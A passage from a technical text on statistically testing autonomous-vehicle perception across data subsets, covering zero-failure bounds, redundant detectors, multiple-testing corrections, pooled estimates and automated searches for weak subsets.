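Patel and Jung moved thresholds in both directions between near and far cars in each of two datasets, between clear weather and rain in nuScenes, and between KITTI and nuScenes. The two datasets had separately trained detectors, so moving a threshold between them changes much more than the location. These eight transfers, with two uncertainty measures, three limits (1%, 5% and 10%) and five random divisions of the data, give 240 outcomes. Of these limits, only 1% was a real target. They used 5% and 10% to explore what the test could detect. They also set targets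 of 0.1% and 0.01%, but never had enough data to choose a threshold for either.

With each frame counted as a unit, 168 of the 240 outcomes were either applicable or not applicable. At the 1% limit, one transfer from nuScenes to KITTI failed in all five divisions, two transfers between near and far failed in some divisions, and no weather transfer failed. At the 10% limit, thresholds transferred to far distances or to rain failed in at least four of the five divisions for at least one uncertainty measure.

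When each recording was counted as one unit, only five of the 240 outcomes were conclusive. All five were "applicable" at the 10% limit on nuScenes, and no transfer was shown to fail. No target limit could be shown to be met on either dataset. For a limit of 1%, the zero-failure bound requires 299 independent recordings to choose a threshold and another 368 to test it. The test needs more because it allows only a 2.5% error on each side. The nuScenes validation data contain 150 recordings, and KITTI's contain 45. Only 24 of the nuScenes recordings are daytime rain, which left 9 to 12 for each step. Even 12 recordings with no failures could only support a limit of about 22%.

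Patel and Jung consider it valid to count recordings rather than frames unless someone shows that the frames are independent. Consecutive annotated nuScenes frames are half a second apart and show the same objects from nearly the same position. Counting frames may still have pointed to real problems. When Patel and Jung kept whole recordings together but counted frames, the transfers that had failed in at least four of the five divisions did so again. But without independence, nobody knows the true error probability of those results.

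At the 1% limit, the transferred thresholds that passed kept at most 29% of the correct detections, and in one transfer they kept almost none. A frame with no remaining detections counts as having no wrong ones, so a detector can meet this target by reporting almost nothing. Even before any threshold was applied, the nuScenes detector had failed to match 60% of the annotated cars. Patel and Jung therefore call for a second target on missed objects.

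AUROC, a common measure of how well uncertainty separates correct detections from wrong ones, would not have shown the problem in rain. It was slightly higher in rain than in clear weather (0.856 against 0.844), but the share of wrong detections rose from 33% to 42%, and the wrong detections were spread differently over the frames.

Patel and Jung list several reasons for caution:

- They tested one detector design, on cars only, and trained the nuScenes networks for about half the usual time.
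- Some "wrong" detections may be real cars that nobody annotated.
- Rainy and clear recordings also differ in place and traffic, so rain may not be the cause of the failures.
- They added the count by recording after fixing the rest of the plan. It ignores variation within a recording, which may make it too strict.
- Recordings cut from one long drive share a vehicle, a day and the weather, so even 150 may overstate the evidence.

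The stated error probability also applies to one outcome at a time, so a team that relies on several has to allow for that. Two of the best-known public datasets are too small to settle whether LiDAR detectors are safe in rain at a 1% limit, so the study does not show that the detectors are unsafe. When the verdict for a condition is "not determined", Patel and Jung advise recording more data or treating the condition as unverified.

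### Recording rare conditions on purpose

A team can collect rare encounters faster by choosing where and when to record. In the allocation example, it would have to drive 15 million kilometres to meet 149 partly hidden pedestrians at night. If it drove only after dark on busy streets lined with parked cars, it might meet one every 100 kilometres and finish in 14,900 kilometres. Patel and Jung recommend this kind of recording for tests of a single condition. It distorts the overall figure, which the team has to correct later by reweighting.

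The recordings still have to be independent and resemble what the vehicle will encounter. If five employees walk out from behind the same van 60 times each, the team has 300 recordings but only five people and one van. Staged scenes can also be easier than real ones, because the actors know a car is coming. A team can reduce both problems by setting quotas for streets, nights and people before it starts recording.

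### Simulated and altered recordings

Simulators can produce any number of pedestrians, but the number of independent ones is still limited. If the software has 30 human figures and ten streets, a million images will repeat the same figures and streets. The same limit applies to altered recordings. *DRIVE-C* (2026), a dataset of driving clips with artificial camera faults, has 78,080 frames in clips of 128 frames, or 610 clips, and each corrupted clip is an altered copy of a clean one. Comparing the two versions is a good way to measure the effect of a fault, but adding another type of fault does not increase the number of independent scenes.

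It is harder to show that the detector fails as often on simulated people as on real ones. Vaicenavicius and colleagues doubt that anyone can build, and justify, a sufficiently accurate model of everything relevant. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) are more hopeful. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, they suggest using neural networks to make simulated images more realistic, but note that simulators still lack variety in objects and environments. To check the match in a rare subset, a team needs real recordings from that subset, which are already scarce. Simulation is therefore more useful for finding weaknesses than for proving that a strict limit is met.

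### Two detectors instead of one

A vehicle with two detectors can brake if either finds the pedestrian, so it fails only when both miss. Suppose they may both miss the same pedestrian in at most 0.01% of cases. Showing this directly with 95% confidence takes almost 30,000 pedestrians without a joint miss. If the detectors fail independently, each may miss up to 1% of pedestrians, because 1% of 1% is 0.01%. If the team splits the 5% error probability equally between the two tests, each test needs only 368 pedestrians without a miss.

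Gottschalk and colleagues apply this reasoning to a whole vehicle. They estimate that proving that a car's perception is clearly safer than a human driver would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled frames and cost over a trillion euros. Using two independent systems would reduce the number to about 52 million frames.

The reduction in required data disappears quickly if the detectors' errors are correlated. If each detector misses a share *p* of pedestrians and the correlation between their errors is *r*, the probability that both miss is *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*). With *p* = 1% and *r* = 0.5, both miss 0.5% of pedestrians, which is fifty times the limit. Even with *r* = 0.01, the share is twice the limit. For the whole vehicle, a correlation of 0.01 raises the best-case estimate from 52 million frames to 37 billion.

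In experiments by Gottschalk and colleagues, pairs of networks that classify handwritten letters had an error correlation of 0.71 when trained on the same data and 0.58 when trained on separate data. Changing the network's design made almost no difference. The correlation was lower, at about 0.25, for networks given views of three-dimensional digits from different angles. Training networks to make different errors lowered the correlation further but also made them less accurate. These are small academic tasks, and Gottschalk and colleagues warn that the results do not directly apply to cameras, LiDAR and radar. Still, the results mean that a team has to show independence rather than assume it. According to the paper, proving that the correlation is low enough takes about as much data as testing the joint failure rate directly.

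Different types of sensor can also fail for the same reason. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that strong light can overexpose a camera and saturate a LiDAR at the same time, which significantly increased safety violations in its tests. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also describes software faults, such as frozen or delayed frames, which corrupt the data before the vehicle combines it across sensors.

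Subsets can make the independence assumption more plausible. Vaicenavicius and colleagues expect the remaining errors of a camera and a LiDAR to be almost unrelated once the weather and the layout of the scene are fixed. The team then has to multiply the miss rates within each subset. Suppose two detectors each have the miss rates from the first example: 0.5% on a clear day, 2% at night in full view and 20% at night when partly hidden. Multiplying the overall rates gives a joint miss rate of 0.83% × 0.83%, or 0.007%. Multiplying within each subset and then averaging gives 0.046%, almost seven times as much, because both detectors miss more people in the same subsets, even though their errors are independent within each one.

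A team can avoid assuming that two detectors' misses are independent by counting joint misses. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) runs a camera detector and a LiDAR detector separately and records for each object whether both, one or neither found it. The share of objects that neither found is the joint miss rate, even if the misses are correlated. However, the zero-failure bound applies to this rate too, so showing that it is within a limit of 0.01% takes almost 30,000 independent pedestrians, with no joint misses, in each subset where the limit applies.

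## Testing many subsets at once

A test with 299 pedestrians can support a 1% limit in one subset. A team with 20 subsets runs 20 such tests, and each can give a wrong result by chance. How to correct for this depends on whether the team is looking for weak subsets or claiming that every subset meets its limit.

### False alarms when looking for weak subsets

Suppose a detector has no weakness in any of 20 subsets, and the test on each subset has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of no false alarms is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one is about 64%.

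In this example of what the corrections do, the team tests 20 subsets of 100 independent pedestrians each against a miss-rate limit of 5%. For each subset, the team calculates a p-value, the probability of at least as many misses as observed if the true miss rate were exactly 5%. A small p-value suggests that the true rate is higher. The table shows the five subsets with the most misses and the value each p-value must not exceed under three methods. The other 15 subsets have at most eight misses and p-values above 12%.

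| Misses in 100 | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.004% | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| 13 | 0.15% | 0.25% | 0.26% | 0.50% |
| 12 | 0.43% | 0.25% | 0.28% | 0.75% |
| 11 | 1.1% | 0.25% | 0.29% | 1.00% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 0.25% | 0.31% | 1.25% |

Without a correction, the team would flag all five.

The Bonferroni method divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, the threshold becomes 0.25%, and the method flags only the first two subsets. This controls the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of one or more false alarms. Each test has at most a 0.25% chance of a false alarm, so the family-wise error rate is at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

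Holm's method gives the same guarantee and never flags fewer subsets. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/20, the next with 5%/19, then 5%/18, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. In this example it also flags two subsets. Its advantage is larger when many subsets are weak, because after ten flags the next p-value only has to be below 0.5%.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged subsets. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies each rank by 5%/20 to get a threshold. It then finds the largest p-value that is at or below its own threshold, and flags that subset and all those ranked before it. In the example, it flags three subsets.

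This method suits a search because a few false alarms among many real weaknesses do little harm. Cherian and Candès (2023) use it for this reason in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*. They audited COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, on 6,781 people grouped by race, sex and age. With the false discovery rate set to 10%, the method flagged nearly every group under 25 as having a false positive rate at least five percentage points above average.

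They also prove that, in large samples, the method works for overlapping groups if each outcome is simply right or wrong and the limit is known in advance. This matters for a team that tests every pair of six attributes, because each pedestrian then belongs to 15 subsets.

Even within a search, some false alarms matter more than others. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) proposes a strict test for formally declaring that a group exceeds a tolerance, and more sensitive tests for early warning. The sensitive tests miss fewer violations but raise more false alarms near the tolerance. The strict test, called "violation certification", can show that a subset exceeds its limit, but passing it does not show that the subset meets the limit.

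### Why a claim about every subset needs no correction

For a safety claim, the team instead assumes that each subset exceeds its limit, and a subset passes only if the data rule this out with 95% confidence. If the team makes its claim only when all 20 subsets pass, 95% confidence for each is enough, and the team doesn't need to raise it to 99.75% to account for the number of tests.

Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, a report that became a journal article in 1982, uses the example of upholstery fabric that has to meet nine standards, including strength, colourfastness and flammability. The buyer tests each property at the full error probability and accepts the fabric only if it passes every test. The proof, with δ as the error probability of each test, takes three lines:

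1. If the claim is false, at least one subset exceeds its limit. Call it *j*.
2. The team makes the claim only if every subset passes, so the probability of making it is at most the probability that *j* passes.
3. Since *j* exceeds its limit, it passes with probability at most δ, so the team makes a false claim with probability at most δ.

The proof does not require independent subsets or knowledge of which subset is *j*. However, each test must be valid, and the pedestrians within each subset must be independent of one another.

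The actual risk is often far below δ. *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021) gives the example of two independent tests that should both fail. The probability that both pass is δ², or 0.25% for δ = 5%.

Because of this slack, *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) notes that researchers may raise the error probability of the individual tests. That would be a mistake in a safety case. Berger shows that the risk of wrongly approving a system is greatest when one property just misses its standard and all the others are very good. A mature pedestrian detector may well fit this description, with excellent results everywhere except among partly hidden people at night. If the team allowed a 10% error probability per test, it would approve such a detector up to 10% of the time.

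### The price of requiring every subset to pass

The same rule makes it hard for a good detector to pass. If a detector has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent subsets, its chance of passing all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. To have an 80% chance of passing all ten, it needs about a 98% chance of passing each one.

The next table assumes a limit of 1%, a confidence level of 95% and a detector whose true miss rate is 0.1% in all ten subsets.

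| Pedestrians per subset | Misses allowed | One subset passes | All ten pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 74% | 5% |
| 473 | 1 | 92% | 42% |
| 628 | 2 | 97% | 77% |
| 773 | 3 | 99% | 92% |

A team that plans for the minimum subset size of 299 will almost certainly fail on at least one subset, even though its detector is ten times better than the limit requires. The team should therefore choose the size of each subset based on the chance that all of them pass. It also has a reason to keep the list of formal limits short, since each one adds a chance of failure, but dropping a subset because it might fail would defeat the purpose of testing subsets.

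### When the ODD shrinks to the subsets that passed

Suppose eight of ten subsets pass, and the team restricts the vehicle to those eight conditions and claims that it is safe in them. The proof no longer applies, because the team would have claimed safety for whichever subsets passed.

In an extreme case, the true miss rate is just above the limit in all ten subsets. Each subset passes by luck about 5% of the time, so the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the team then restricts the ODD to the subsets that passed, it will approve at least one condition with a miss rate above the limit in about 40% of such projects.

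*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) makes the same distinction for software experiments. The experimenter divides the error probability among the tests if any one success is enough, but keeps it unchanged if every test has to succeed.

Each of the eight claims has its own 5% error probability, but the relevant error probability is the joint one, because the same vehicle will drive in all eight conditions and its safety case fails if any one of the claims is false. Some statisticians would object that the claims are separate. *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) argues that a researcher who tests several individual hypotheses, and draws a conclusion about each one alone, needs no correction. The safety case, however, draws a conclusion from all eight claims together.

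With a Bonferroni correction for ten tests, each subset has to pass at a significance level of 0.5% instead of 5%. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% then takes 528 pedestrians without a miss instead of 299. The team has to correct for all ten subsets it tested, even though it kept only eight.

Cherian and Candès also control the family-wise error rate when they certify that groups perform adequately, since they consider a false certificate worse than a false flag. They use the bootstrap, which redraws the test data many times with replacement to estimate how much results vary by chance. This method accounts for overlap between groups, so it can certify more of them than Bonferroni can. But the error guarantee holds only for large samples. In one of their simulations with a nominal error rate of 10%, the actual rate was between 14.5% and 17% for 100 to 400 data points. For small subsets,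 exact binomial tests with Bonferroni or Holm are safer.

A team can also avoid the correction by fixing the order of the tests in advance. It might start with clear days, continue with lit streets at night and end with heavy rain, testing each at the full 5% level and stopping at the first failure. The ODD then consists of the conditions that passed. It can include a bad condition only if the first bad one in the list passes, which happens at most 5% of the time. Patel and Jung use the same method to choose an uncertainty threshold from a list of candidates. However, one early failure excludes every later condition, including those that would have passed.

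Patel and Jung advise dividing the error probability by the number of outcomes when a safety argument relies on several. This is compatible with Berger's advice, because the two address different uses of the results. Dividing is right if the argument relies on whichever outcomes turned out well, and the divisor should then be the total number of tests. It is also right if a later calculation uses the numerical values of all the subsets' upper bounds, because all of them then have to hold. It is stricter than necessary if the team listed the subsets and limits beforehand and claims nothing unless every subset passes.

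### The worst subset looks worse than it is

Engineers often summarise a table of subsets by its worst result. Suppose a detector's true miss rate for pedestrians is 5% in each of 20 subsets, and the team tests 100 pedestrians in each. Chance alone makes the expected worst result 9.4% and the expected best 1.4%, a gap of eight percentage points between subsets with the same true rate. With 1,000 pedestrians in each subset, the expected worst result falls to about 6.3%.

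Small subsets are the most likely to show extreme miss rates by chance. If the true miss rate is 5%, a subset of 20 people has a 26% chance of an observed miss rate of 10% or more, while for a subset of 1,000 the chance is close to zero.

*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows that this upward bias affects the usual summaries of differences between groups, including the gap between the best and worst. The expected variance of the observed rates exceeds the true variance between groups by exactly the average sampling variance. In the example with 100 people per subset, the true variance is zero, but sampling alone gives the observed rates a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points.

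Ordinary bootstrap intervals do not solve the problem, because each redrawn dataset adds more sampling noise to results that already contain some. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract the sampling variance twice, once for the original data and once for the redrawing. On a public income dataset, the uncorrected measures indicated statistically significant differences between groups, which disappeared after the correction.

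This bias makes the worst subset look worse than it is, so it does not make a per-subset claim less safe. But it distorts a parity claim and can mislead engineers about whether a repair worked. If they pick the subset with a 9.4% miss rate, retrain the detector and test 100 new people, they can expect a miss rate of about 5% even if retraining changed nothing. To measure the effect of retraining, they should run the old and new detectors on the same new recordings.

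### Why "no significant difference" is weak evidence

A detector can perform much worse on a small subset without the difference being statistically significant, so a lack of significant differences does not show that it works equally well everywhere. Suppose a subset has 20 pedestrians and a true miss rate of 15%, three times the average of 5%. A test at the 5% level flags this subset only if the detector misses at least four pedestrians, which happens 35% of the time. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 subsets, the test flags it only if the detector misses at least six, which happens 7% of the time.

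Correcting for multiple tests reduces false alarms but also makes real weaknesses harder to find. A team that wanted to report no weaknesses could test many small subsets and apply a strict correction.

A subset with one miss in 20 has exactly the average miss rate of 5%, but the upper confidence bound on its miss rate is about 22%. Although the subset does not differ significantly from the average, its true miss rate could be four times the average.

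Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, met this problem in hospital data. They tested a model that selects diabetes patients for follow-up care on 5,000 patients, divided into 32 groups by race, age and sex. Nearly half of the groups had fewer than 25 patients. They detected no variation between groups in the share of patients the model wrongly left out, but the confidence intervals were very wide. They concluded that the samples were too small to show whether the model performed equally well for all groups.

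In a safety argument, the result for a subset with too little data is "not determined". Patel and Jung warn that this result can hide an exceeded limit.

### Borrowing strength from other subsets

When a subset is small, a team can estimate its miss rate partly from similar subsets. Results for rain at dusk, for example, may say something about rain at night. Statisticians call this borrowing strength. A hierarchical model does it by assuming that the true rates of all subsets come from a common distribution, which it estimates from the data. It then moves each subset's observed rate towards the common mean. This is known as shrinkage, and in its simplest form the estimate is

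common mean + *B* × (observed rate − common mean), with *B* = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where τ² is the variance of the true rates between subsets and σ² is the sampling variance of this subset's observed rate. A large subset has a small σ², so *B* is close to 1 and the estimate hardly moves. A small subset moves a long way, especially if the subsets seem to be much alike.

Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based metrics*, tested a more elaborate version on medical prediction models. They took small samples from large datasets to check their estimates against the full data. Borrowing strength generally gave more accurate estimates than using each group's own data alone, especially for the smallest groups. Herlihy and colleagues later compared several methods on hospital data. Their own regression method and two classical forms of shrinkage were about equally accurate, and all three clearly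 beat the plain group averages and the method by Miller and colleagues.

The results depend on the model that links the subsets. In the experiments by Miller and colleagues, a model that treated attributes as separate effects did worse than the plain averages when the attributes interacted. The attributes also interact in the pedestrian example. The detector misses about 0.4% of people in full view by day, 1% of partly hidden people by day and 2% of people in full view at night. A model that adds the separate effects of darkness and being partly hidden would predict a miss rate of 2.6% for partly hidden people at night, but the true rate is 20%.

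### How 20% becomes 2.7%

Suppose the detector misses 4 of 20 pedestrians in a subset, while the mean miss rate over all subsets is 1%. Giving this mean a prior weight of 200 is equivalent to adding 200 imaginary pedestrians, of whom the detector misses two. The subset's estimated miss rate becomes (4 + 2) / (20 + 200), or 2.7%.

The pooled model's 95% upper bound is 4.7%, so the subset would pass a limit of 5%. But the subset's own data, which are the only direct evidence about it, show with the same confidence that the rate is at least about 7%.

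A weight of 200 around a mean of 1% assumes that true miss rates vary between subsets with a standard deviation of only 0.7 percentage points. Under that assumption, a subset with a true rate of 20% is almost impossible, so the model attributes four misses to chance. Estimating the weight from the data doesn't solve this problem, because 19 similar subsets can produce a large weight that hides the one that differs.

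Confidence intervals can be accurate on average even if the interval for the weakest group is usually wrong. Herlihy and colleagues found that the intervals from the method by Miller and colleagues contained the true value too rarely, while those from their own method contained it about as often as they should, averaged over all groups. In their second experiment, on speech recognition, their method moved the estimates for the groups with the highest and lowest error rates towards the mean.

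In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) avoid most of this problem by estimating each driving situation separately, with a prior weight of only two. They tested a detector on BDD100K, where it found 65% of people overall but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. Changing the prior from pessimistic to optimistic raised the estimate for that situation from 22% to 28%. A prior with a weight of 200, centred on the overall 65%, would have given an estimate of 61% and almost hidden the weakness.

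Wrong labels can have a similar effect by accident. When Herd and colleagues deliberately assigned some clear-day results to the foggy situation, even a small share of them visibly raised the estimate for the foggy situation.

### When pooling is defensible in a safety argument

Pooling is easy to justify while engineers are looking for faults. Shrunken estimates rank weak subsets better than raw estimates do, because tiny subsets with one unlucky miss no longer fill the top of the list. Shrunken estimates also help a team estimate how many recordings it will need. The team should still check the raw counts, since 4 misses in 20 deserve attention whatever the pooled estimate is.

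Pooling is much harder to defend as evidence that a subset meets its limit. The team would have to show why the detector should behave similarly in the pooled subsets, for example because dawn and dusk have the same light levels and sun angles. It would also have to fix the model and the prior weight before testing, and show that the verdict stays the same with a much smaller weight. It should check the model against each subset's own data, as Miller and colleagues recommend. They advise going back to the plain estimate if the model fails this check. With 20 pedestrians, however, the check can detect only large discrepancies.

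Pooling is safer when it can only make the result worse. A team can shrink each subset's estimate towards a pessimistic value, such as a miss rate above the limit, so that a subset with little data fails until its own recordings show that it meets the limit. It can also calculate both the pooled and the separate upper bound and use the higher one. Miller and colleagues write that "There is no substitute for better data", and neither approach reduces the number of pedestrians the team has to record.

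## Searching for weak subsets that nobody listed

The tests described above cover only subsets that somebody listed. If the detector often misses people carrying umbrellas, and nobody listed umbrellas, those tests will not reveal it. Search methods look for unlisted weak subsets in the test data, either by trying combinations of attributes or by grouping similar images.

### Collapsed lungs with and without a drain

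The term "hidden stratification" comes from medicine. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses it for unrecognised subsets of cases that affect how well a model works. Its clearest example is a model that detects 14 conditions in chest X-rays. The model's AUC for one of them, collapsed lung, was 0.87, meaning it had an 87% chance of ranking a random image with the condition above a random image without it.

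A radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. Labeling the drains in the test images showed that the AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and only 0.77 for cases without one. About 80% of the cases had a drain, so the average mostly reflected patients who were already being treated, although the model did worse on untreated patients, whose lives may be in danger.

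The paper compares three ways to find such subsets. Experts can write a fuller list in advance and label the test data accordingly, as in the earlier sections. Labeling showed that a hip-fracture model with 98.1% recall found only 90.0% of subtle fractures, but this method depends on the experts thinking of the right subsets. People can also look for patterns in the model's errors, which is how the drains were noticed, but rare patterns are easy to miss. Finally, an algorithm can group the images. With a simple clustering method, drains appeared in 17% of the cases in a high-error cluster and 84% of those in a low-error one. On X-rays of arms and legs, the same method failed to separate images with metal implants from the rest (29% against 26%).

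According to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), clinically important failures still do not always match the attributes that developers have recorded.

### Slice Finder and the subset it can skip

If every pedestrian in the test set has attribute labels, a program can search the combinations. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, describe one called Slice Finder. It compares each subset with all the remaining data in two ways. A significance test (Welch's t-test) checks whether chance could explain the higher error. The effect size measures how large the difference is relative to the spread of the errors:

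effect size = √2 × (mean error in the subset − mean error in the rest) / √(variance in the subset + variance in the rest)

By a common rule of thumb, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The program needs to check both effect size and statistical significance because a trivial difference can be statistically significant in a large dataset.

The search starts with single attribute values, such as "night", and tests the largest subsets first. It then adds a second attribute, then a third. Nobody knows in advance how many tests this will take, so Slice Finder controls false discoveries with α-investing. This method starts with a budget of error probability, uses some of it on each test and adds some back after each discovery.

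Once Slice Finder flags a subset, it does not divide it further, because the parts would be smaller and harder to describe. A lower effect-size threshold can therefore cause it to miss the weakest subset, even though it flags smaller effects. In the 0.83% example, the detector misses 3.8% of all pedestrians at night and 0.5% by day, which gives "night" an effect size of 0.23. With a threshold of 0.2, the program flags "night" and never examines people who are partly hidden at night, whose effect size is 0.67. With a threshold of 0.4, which Chung and colleagues used in several experiments, the program does not flag "night", so it continues searching and finds the weaker subset.

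To test Slice Finder, Chung and colleagues created weak subsets by flipping half the labels in randomly chosen groups. Its search identified these subsets more accurately than a decision tree did, and much more accurately than clustering did.

### SliceLine's score by hand

Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, also object that Slice Finder's stopping rule may hide the subsets with the largest errors. Their program gives every subset a score and reports the highest:

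score = *a* × (error rate in the subset / overall error rate − 1) − (1 − *a*) × (size of the dataset / size of the subset − 1)

The first part rewards a high error rate, the second penalises a small size, and *a* sets their relative weight. The program reports only subsets that score above zero, which is the score of the whole dataset.

For people partly hidden at night, the error ratio is 20% / 0.83% = 24.1 and the size ratio is 100. With *a* = 0.95, the score is 0.95 × 23.1 − 0.05 × 99 = 17.0. The table also uses the earlier assumptions that 9,000 of the clear-day pedestrians are partly hidden and that the detector misses 1% of them.

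| Subset | Pedestrians | Miss rate | Score, *a* = 0.95 | Score, *a* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night, partly hidden | 1,000 | 20% | 17.0 | −38.0 |
| Night | 10,000 | 3.8% | 2.9 | −2.7 |
| Partly hidden | 10,000 | 2.9% | 1.9 | −3.3 |
| Night, in full view | 9,000 | 2% | 0.8 | −4.4 |
| Clear day | 90,000 | 0.5% | −0.4 | −0.3 |

The program ranks the right subset first by a wide margin when the weight is 0.95, but reports nothing when the weight is 0.5, because no subset then scores above zero. Sagadeeva and Boehm list 0.5 as the default in their pseudocode but use 0.95 in most of their experiments, so a team that copies the pseudocode could conclude that this detector has no weak subsets.

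SliceLine can search very large tables because it skips most combinations without losing any of the top results. A combination can't contain more people, or more misses, than any of the subsets it combines. If a subset is below the minimum size, the search can therefore skip every combination that includes it. It can do the same if a subset has too few misses to score above zero. In this example, with *a* = 0.95, 50 misses are too few at any permitted size. On a census dataset, searching combinations of up to three attributes took 5.6 seconds.

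The minimum subset size can cause the search to miss groups that matter for safety. The default is 1% of the dataset, and the 1,000 people partly hidden at night are exactly 1%. If the team adds another 90,000 clear-day pedestrians, the minimum rises to 1,900 and the search skips those 1,000 people. A team should therefore set the minimum as a fixed number of people, although a lower minimum made the search more than ten times slower on some datasets.

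SliceLine also has no significance test. Sagadeeva and Boehm argue that large minimum subset sizes and manual inspection make false discoveries unlikely. That is reasonable for subsets of several thousand, but in a test set of 5,000 pedestrians the default minimum is 50, which is small enough for a few chance misses to put a subset at the top of the list.

### Searching images that have no labels

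Slice Finder and SliceLine can only combine attributes that are in the table. Other methods use a network's internal representation of each image, a list of several hundred numbers that the network computes before producing its output. Similar images tend to have similar lists, so these methods can treat each image as a point and look for regions where the network makes many errors.

d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, use the last hidden layer of the model under test. Their program places a round "spotlight" in this space, which gives each image a weight that falls from one at the centre to zero at the edge. It then moves and resizes the spotlight to make the weighted average error as high as possible. The total weight has to stay above a minimum, about 2% of the dataset for images, or the spotlight would shrink to the few worst cases. To find another region, the program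 discounts the errors it has already covered and starts again.

"The Spotlight: A General Method for Discovering Systematic Errors in Deep Learning Models" tests its method on a model that predicts gender from photographs of faces. The first five spotlights, which are groups of images that the model represents similarly and that have high average error, contained mainly faces in profile, young children, faces in shadow or partly covered, Black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. The method had no labels for age or race. But the images with the highest individual errors had no clear pattern. Results on chest X-rays were more ambiguous.

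DOMINO (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) usually represents the data using a separate model from the one under test. For ordinary photographs this is CLIP, which places images and phrases in the same space. DOMINO assumes that the data consist of clusters, each with a typical position in that space, a typical true label and a typical prediction by the model under test, and it fits all three together. A weight sets how much the labels and predictions count. If it is too low, the clusters are coherent but may contain few errors, and if it is too high, unrelated errors are grouped together. DOMINO then describes each cluster with the closest phrase from a long list.

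The choice of representation affects what a search can find. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training teaches networks to ignore variation irrelevant to the label, such as differences in how an image was taken. If such a difference still causes errors, the affected images may not lie close together in the model's own representation, so clustering may miss them. This fits DOMINO's results on ordinary photographs, where CLIP's representation did nearly 15 percentage points better than the one from the model under test.

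Spotlight and DOMINO were built for models that classify whole images. A team can use them on a pedestrian detector by cropping each annotated person from the image and recording whether the detector found that person. This covers missed pedestrians but not false detections.

### How many planted weaknesses the methods find

To measure how well such methods work, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases, each with a dataset, a model and at least one known weak subset. They created the weaknesses by making a group rare in the training data, by linking the correct answer to an irrelevant feature, or by giving a group more wrong labels. The cases cover photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity.

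In tests that always contained a planted weak subset, DOMINO found it in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, the first phrase it gave to describe the subset was the subset's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of weakness.

Even when a method succeeds on the main measure, it may have found only part of the planted subset. The measure counts how many of the ten images that best fit a discovered cluster belong to the planted subset. All ten can belong to it even if the cluster leaves out most of the subset. *GH-ESD* (2025) explains that researchers rarely measure how much of a subset a method recovers because discovered and planted subsets can split or merge, so the result depends on how one pairs them up.

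Newer methods do better on these benchmarks. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) reports higher scores than earlier methods for all three types of weakness, on a public collection of 886 cases. GH-ESD uses a large language model and a vision-language model to search for errors on individual objects, which is closer to what a pedestrian detector needs. But a planted weakness is usually a single concept that can be named, and real weaknesses may be less clear-cut.

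### Naming what a cluster has in common

A cluster of missed pedestrians is of little use until someone can say what the pedestrians have in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) tested discovery methods with human users and found that different people form different hypotheses from the same cluster. It also found that a description can fit most of the images in a cluster even though the model does not do badly on all images that match the description.

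When the missed cases returned by a search share a feature, the team has to label everyone with that feature, including those the detector found, to check whether the detector is weak on them. Suppose a search returns 40 missed pedestrians, 36 of them with umbrellas. If the test set contains 4,500 people with umbrellas and the detector found all the others, its miss rate for people with umbrellas is 0.8%, about the same as the overall rate. The 36 may have something else in common, such as an umbrella held low enough to cover the head.

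Automatic descriptions still need this check. *VISLIX* (2025), which presents an interactive tool for examining object detectors, warns that such descriptions are often too general and miss subtle errors. In the test on celebrity photographs by Gannamaneni and colleagues, described earlier, DOMINO's top cluster contained 64% of all the model's errors, a group too broad to give engineers much idea of what to repair.

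### Confirming a find on other data

The worst results of a search are partly bad luck, as in any table of subsets. Suppose a detector has a true miss rate of 5% everywhere, and the team searches 240 independent subsets of 100 pedestrians each. The chance that at least one subset has 12 or more misses is about 64%.

The search result is therefore a hypothesis that the team needs to test on other data. The team can divide its recordings into two parts, search the first and measure the candidates on the second. In the second part, the subset from the example would have about five misses in 100. A subset with a true miss rate of 15% would have ten or more about 94% of the time, while one with a true rate of 5% would have that many less than 3% of the time. The team only has to correct for the number of candidates it tests on the second part, perhaps five, rather than for all 240 subsets it searched.

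The split has to keep whole recordings together, for the same reason that a split between training and test data does. The team also has to settle on the description before it looks at the second part. Changing "people with umbrellas" to "people with dark umbrellas" afterwards because the numbers look more striking would be another search.

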